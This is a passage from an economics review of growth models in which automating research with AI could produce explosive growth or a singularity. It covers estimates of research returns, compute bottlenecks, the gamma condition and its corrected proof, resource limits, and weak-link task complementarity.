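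Falling ability among human researchers may also have made r look too low. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labor force in research tripled, largely because many more people went to college, and the newcomers were on average less able. Ekerdt and Wu infer this partly from the lower earnings of people who moved out of research compared with those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving were less able than average. Their surveys of researchers' earnings begin in 1992, so the estimate for earlier decades depends more on the model.

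If researchers' average ability fell, effective research input grew more slowly than the number of researchers, so the same growth in technology implies a higher r. Correcting for this multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85, and Trammell and Korinek give the corresponding r as about 3/5. An AI developer can copy its most capable system, so expanding research need not lower average ability. An r of 3/5 is still too low for a singularity, but with fully automated research it gives steady growth of 1.5 times the population growth rate, compared with 0.5 times when r is 1/3. The other mechanisms would then have to raise λ by two thirds to reach the threshold, instead of tripling it.

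### Returns in chips and software

Better chips and software increase the number of virtual researchers that a given investment can support. Trammell and Korinek think that if r in these fields is above 1, the number of virtual researchers could explode and drive explosive growth more generally.

On a steady path, technology grows r times as fast as the research input, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

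Semiconductor efficiency has doubled about every 18 months, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 46% a year (59% from one year to the next). According to Trammell and Korinek, the industry's research workforce grew one fifth as fast, or about 9% a year, so r is about 5.

This calculation assumes that all the progress came from the industry's own research. If half of the growth in efficiency came from discoveries in other fields, the industry's own r would be 2.5, and if four fifths did, it would be 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead count relevant research in other fields as part of the input. That lowers r only if this outside research grew faster than research on chips. They also note that factory experience and economies of scale made chips cheaper, which makes the usual estimates too high.

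The value of r also depends on which inputs are counted. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start with an r of 5 for all inputs to chip research. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r for thinking alone is 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6. After allowing for diminishing returns and physical limits, they still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

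High returns in one field may do little for the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. In their view, growth is determined by the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power (compute) for a given result. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI language models become twice as efficient about every six months, though Trammell and Korinek cite them for a doubling every year. The most relevant estimate of r that Eth and Davidson found is Epoch AI's for image recognition, which uses the number of people publishing in the field as the research input.

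| Field | r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.33 | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy, corrected for researchers' ability | 0.6 | Trammell and Korinek, from Ekerdt and Wu |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | Eth and Davidson |

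These software estimates leave out improvements that let AI do new things. Including them, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, but they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

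The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software on given hardware eventually reaches a physical limit. That limit may be far off. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. Just matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be roughly a hundredfold improvement.

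### If experiments need computing power

The researchers who made AI software more efficient also had rapidly growing compute for experiments. Leaving out that compute makes their work look more productive than it was. The image recognition figures imply that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months, while software efficiency doubled every nine months. The compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. If compute for experiments grew as fast and has half the weight in a Cobb-Douglas research input, that input doubled about every eight months, and r falls from 1.4 to 0.9.

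Counting compute as a research input also raises the threshold. If compute is fixed, only the labor half of the research input can grow, so r would have to be above 2.

More recent estimates of efficiency growth are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. With the same growth in inputs as before, r would be about 1.75. That is still below 2, but r would only have to exceed 1 if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments in the same proportion, because both halves of the input would then grow.

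Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments, since a given system takes less compute to train. They add that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But experiments won't take less compute if they have to be nearly as large as the latest models to be useful, and developers use each gain in efficiency to build more capable models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that some algorithms only work well at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when compute is plentiful, so part of what looks like software progress may be due to the growth of hardware.

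Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The ratio of compute to staff rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in the relative price of labor. This makes the two gross substitutes, with ρ at about 0.6, so an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion on fixed hardware.

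Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the response to relative prices was indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labor nearly perfect complements. An explosion would then require φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

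The existing data cannot show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI taking over research tasks but leaves how compute is divided among its uses to later work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct experiments because the existing data are weak.

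Even if compute limits research enough to prevent a singularity, software may improve a lot first. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with ρ = −0.2, which makes compute and labor gross complements. An unlimited supply of AI researchers then speeds up software progress about 30-fold at most. If efficiency initially doubles every six months, r = 1.4, λ = 1, and the full 30-fold speed-up happens at once, progress returns to its old pace after about a year because further improvements get harder to find. By then software is nearly 120 times as efficient, compared with four times if progress had stayed at the old pace.

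### Limits on parallel research

More researchers may not help beyond a certain point if experiments have to be done in sequence. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the growth rate rises with the research input but never exceeds a ceiling. If growth is now 2% and the ceiling is 6%, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could only triple it. In this case, λ and 1−φ in the idea production function are both close to zero. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it gives only the ratio of the two.

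The idea comes from models that Trammell discusses in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In these models, a constant number of researchers per product is enough for steady growth, and a larger population develops more products instead of improving each one faster. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls for individual products, but Trammell replies that companies may drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and switch to a new one that still has room for improvement.

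Trammell also found that in nearly all of these models, an economy could produce infinite output in almost no time by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products. The exception is a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers working on the same product soon add very little. Trammell finds such a limit reasonable, since perhaps no number of researchers could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. He finds it much less plausible that economies could have grown explosively all along but failed to coordinate their research. His best guess is that most of the fall in research productivity reflects ideas getting harder to find, as in the semi-endogenous models.

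A limit on how much research can be done in parallel would cap growth, but better technology might raise that limit. Faster computers, for instance, shorten the experiments that run on them. Trammell and Korinek write that, for now, we can only speculate about whether this would allow explosive growth.

### Data and profits

Research may also need information that only real economic activity produces. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has advanced quickly in recent years because developers learned to use the vast amount of data on the internet, and that further advances may depend on recording what people learn in their work. If such data and computing power are gross complements, data will eventually limit the research input.

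The supply of these data grows with output, and more efficient software doesn't increase it directly. The research input would then grow in proportion to A, just as capital did when machines replaced researchers, and the r that matters would be the one for the whole economy. If that r is still one third, a shortage of data would prevent a singularity even if r for software were 2 or 3.

Creative destruction, the replacement of old inventions by new ones, could limit growth by making research unprofitable. Ignoring interest, an invention that earns $10 million a year is worth $100 million if it stays ahead for ten years, but less than $1 million if a better one replaces it after a month. Trammell and Korinek note that many growth models treat capital as the only input to research and still don't produce a growth explosion, because firms stop investing when new inventions replace old ones too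 quickly.

Aghion and colleagues show that partial automation could reduce growth. In their model, each invention requires one step that machines can do and another that only people can do. Faster machines shorten the time an inventor can expect to earn profits, so firms spend less on the human step. If inventions followed one another instantly, the private return to human research would fall to zero and growth would taper off.

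Creative destruction would cap growth only where research has to pay for itself through temporary monopolies. Governments could fund projects that earn no monopoly profit, and if automation makes research cheaper, a shorter monopoly can still cover the cost.

### Delays

Training a new AI system can take months, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each run instead took 75% as long as the one before, they would fit into eight months. Developers would have to use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training, so progress would accelerate more slowly.

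A fixed delay has a greater effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a lag of a few years before additional AI research effort leads to technological progress. The research input behind today's progress would then depend on the technology of a few years ago, which is finite. If φ is below 1, technology therefore cannot become infinite at any finite date, however large r is. If r is above 1, growth can still accelerate without limit, which is a Type I explosion. The growth rate eventually rises by a factor of about r during each lag, so if r is 1.5 and the lag is two years, it rises by about 50% every two years.

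## Automating research and ordinary production together

In the models so far, people make all the goods, including the research machines. If machines make goods too, better technology adds to capital in a second way. It raises output, people invest part of the extra output in new machines, and those machines produce more output, part of which people invest again. Each improvement in technology then gives research more capital than in the earlier models, so a singularity no longer requires r above 1.

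### The γ condition

Let goods production be Cobb-Douglas, with a constant population:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Technology now multiplies the work of machines as well as people. Research is Cobb-Douglas too, with machines doing a share a of its tasks, and each sector uses a fixed fraction of the capital stock. If capital stays in proportion to output, as Trammell and Korinek suppose in their short derivation, then K ∝ A·K^α, which gives

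K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With α = 1/2, for example, doubling technology eventually quadruples capital. When people made all the goods, it only doubled it. Substituting for K in the research equation gives g ∝ A^ψ, where

ψ = a·λ/(1−α) − (1−φ)

This is positive, and there is a singularity, if

γ = a·r/(1−α) > 1

Growth is exponential when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1, output grows only as a power of time. For example, if research is fully automated and λ = 1, φ = −2 (so r = 1/3) and α = 1/3, then γ = 0.5 and output eventually grows as the cube of time. Its growth rate is 3% in year 100 and 1.5% in year 200. If the population grows at rate n, technology growth instead settles at r·n/(1−γ).

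The condition can also be written as a·r + α > 1, which is closer to the intuition Trammell and Korinek give. If capital rises by 1%, output rises by α% because more machines make goods, and eventually by another a·r% because more machines do research. If the two add up to more than 1%, output has risen by a larger percentage than capital, and saving out of that output makes capital grow faster in the next round.

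If research is fully automated, α must exceed 2/3 when r = 1/3, or 2/5 when r = 3/5, the estimate corrected for researchers' ability. If machines do only half of research tasks, the thresholds rise to 5/6 and 7/10. At α = 0.95 and r = 1/3, machines need to do only about 15% of research tasks. Aghion and colleagues illustrate the condition with φ = 1/2 and an exponent of 1/2 on capital in both sectors, which gives γ = 2. But φ = 1/2 implies r = 2 if λ = 1. With r = 1/3, γ is only 1/3 when machines do half the tasks in both sectors.

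The exponent α in this model stays the same however much capital people accumulate. But capital and labor are currently gross complements, so if capital alone kept growing, its share of income would fall towards zero, and a singularity would again require r above 1 even with research fully automated. Capital's current share of about a third therefore does not mean that α is 1/3 and the economy is halfway to the threshold of 2/3.

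Automating more tasks does not necessarily raise capital's share of income. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over nearly 100% of production tasks, yet capital's share settles at about one third and growth stays steady. The γ condition can be met only if machines become better substitutes for labor.

### The proof and its correction

The γ condition comes from the third of four examples of singularities in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The condition is right, but the last step of the published proof is wrong. Trammell found the error and supplied another proof, which Trammell and Korinek include in an appendix to the 2023 version of their paper. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones credits Trammell's note "Growth given Cobb-Douglas Automation" and also links to what he calls an elegant proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

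The short derivation gives the right condition but leaves out capital's lag behind output. Trammell's proof therefore follows the growth rates of technology, g, and of capital, g_K, separately. In proportional terms, they change at these rates:

g changes at the rate a·λ·g_K − (1−φ)·g

g_K changes at the rate g − (1−α)·g_K

Technology growth therefore speeds up when g/g_K is below a·r, and capital growth speeds up when g/g_K is above 1−α. Both can speed up together only if the ratio lies between 1−α and a·r. That range exists only if a·r > 1−α, which is equivalent to γ > 1.

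Growth rates can also rise in a Type I explosion, so rising rates alone do not prove a singularity. Trammell multiplies the two growth rates together, as Aghion and colleagues did for automated research, and finds that g² exceeds a constant times A^φ·K^(a·λ+α−1). The limits on the ratio also keep K between two powers of A. Substituting the appropriate power for K shows that g² stays above a positive power of A, which is enough for a singularity.

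The proof printed in 2023 has a gap of its own. It states that unless γ = 1, neither growth rate can switch between rising and falling. But an economy that starts with little technology for its amount of capital has very fast technology growth, which first slows and only later speeds up. The gap is easy to close. Subtracting the second rate of change from the first shows that g/g_K always moves towards

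(a·λ + 1 − α)/(2 − φ)

When γ is above 1, this value lies between 1−α and a·r. The economy therefore enters the range and stays there, and the rest of the proof applies from then on.

The same ratio gives the date of the singularity, t*. Capital eventually grows as (t*−t)^(−q) and output as (t*−t)^(−(q+1)), where

q = (2−φ)/[a·λ − (1−φ)·(1−α)]

The number of years until the singularity is then (q + 1) divided by the annual growth rate of output. The table is for full automation of research with λ = 1 and φ = −2, in an economy that is already on this path and whose output is growing by 10% a year.

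| α | γ | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 410 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 57 |
| 1 | infinite | 50 |

An economy that barely passes the threshold could therefore grow for centuries before its growth looked explosive.

### When machines can do all the work

If machines are gross substitutes for labor in making goods, capital eventually dominates production, as it did in research. Output becomes proportional to A·K, which corresponds to α = 1. Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if technology stops improving, output grows exponentially, because machines can build more machines without more workers.

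Better technology now raises the growth rate of capital as well as its level. If technology improves by a steady 2% a year, the growth rate of output eventually doubles every 35 years, a Type I explosion. This could happen if there is a limit to how fast research can go. Growth also explodes this way if a fixed number of people remain essential to research, because technology keeps improving, though more and more slowly.

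If machines also do some fixed share of research in the Cobb-Douglas sense, a singularity occurs for any positive r. When 1−α is zero, even a very small a·r makes γ infinite. Fishing out can mean that each percentage point of technology growth requires many percentage points of capital growth, but it cannot stop capital growth from accelerating. With λ = 1, φ = −2 and research fully automated, capital grows four times as fast as technology on the way to the singularity. If machines do only a tenth of research, capital grows 40 times as fast as technology.

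### Land, energy and materials

Machines need land, energy and minerals, so α cannot quite reach 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and treat that share as constant (the Cobb-Douglas assumption). Full automation of production then raises α to about 0.95. If technology improves at a constant rate, output growth settles at 1/(1−α) times that rate. Increasing α from 1/3 to 0.95 therefore raises the multiple from 1.5 to 20, so 1% technology growth produces 20% output growth. If machines also do more than 15% of research, a resource share of 5% does not prevent a singularity, even with r at one third.

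A resource that is a gross complement to everything else is a much stronger limit. Output is then proportional to the effective supply of the resource, however many machines there are, and that supply grows only as people or machines learn to use the resource better. If the technology for using it improves in step with A, capital and output can grow only in proportion to A, as they did when people made all the goods. The test is again whether r is above 1. If r is one third and the population is constant, growth eventually fades even with both sectors fully automated.

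Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a long time before it slows. It would begin to slow only once the resource share had risen enough to reverse the γ condition. With research fully automated and r = 1/3, the share would have to rise from under 5% to above one third.

They also doubt that a hard limit is close, because people use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But if energy use rises in proportion to output, explosive growth could use up that margin quickly. On the path in the table with α = 0.95, output rises 5,000-fold in about 44 years, 13 years before the singularity.

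### Research fields that help each other

A single research equation for the whole economy leaves out the differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Anton Korinek co-wrote, models a network of fields in which research and automation in one field make research in others more productive. In the model, growth explodes if two feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. These are a technological loop between fields and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research.

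Trammell and Korinek describe an earlier version of this work as a generalization of the γ condition. With one field, the two loops correspond to the two terms in a·r + α > 1. Suppose instead that there are two fields, chips and software, that machines do all the research in both, and that spending on both is fixed. A 1% improvement in either field then supports 1% more virtual researchers in both, and growth explodes if the two values of r add to more than 1. Two fields, each with an r of 0.6, could therefore explode together, although neither could alone.

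Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A date this close is possible because software already improves very fast. The general rule is that a singularity is 1/(ψ·g0) years away, so a technology that triples every year (g0 of about 1.1) would reach one in six years with a ψ of only 0.15. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether r for software is above the threshold, which existing estimates do not settle.

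It also depends on how the automated 5% combines with everything else. Suppose machines become a million times as productive at tasks that account for 5% of a sector's costs. If the sector is Cobb-Douglas, its output doubles. If its tasks are gross complements with ρ = −1, its output rises by only about 5%, and further improvement in those tasks cannot raise it beyond that. Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite such bottlenecks, as long as task automation advances fast enough.

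### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate how fast is fast enough from the history of automation. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes at any single task, but the tasks are strong gross complements, with ρ at about −2.3. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

The direct gains from automating a fixed set of tasks are then small. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by (1−s)^(1/ρ). Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, would raise output by 18%. These calculations leave out any effect on research. They are also sensitive to ρ. Automating cognitive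 work would raise output by 50% at ρ = −1 and more than triple it at ρ = −1/3.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They set λ = 1 and φ = −2, so r is again one third. But an improvement in ideas raises the productivity of machines by a multiple, which they estimate from past data. In US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

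If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, people would be 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% after 20 years, and becomes infinite after about 40, around 2060 in the simulation. That date assumes the faster improvement began in 2020, so the 40-year figure is more useful than the date.

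Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that works like γ, with a singularity if it is above 1. It is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. At 2.06, with growth starting at 4.2%, the simple rule for the date puts the singularity 23 years away. Weak links nearly double that time. If people always have to do some of the tasks, there is no singularity in either case, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

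The historical estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". According to its answers, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If automation advanced half as fast, the gap of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1.

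The model also uses a single automation process for goods and research, because it treats research as a use of ordinary output. It therefore cannot represent the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate, in which software research is fully automated while most other work is not. Even the faster of the two calibrations assumes that AI takes over tasks no faster than computers have in their own industry. If AI can automate the remaining tasks much faster, the wait could be far shorter than 40 years, even if tasks are as complementary as Jones and Tonetti assume.
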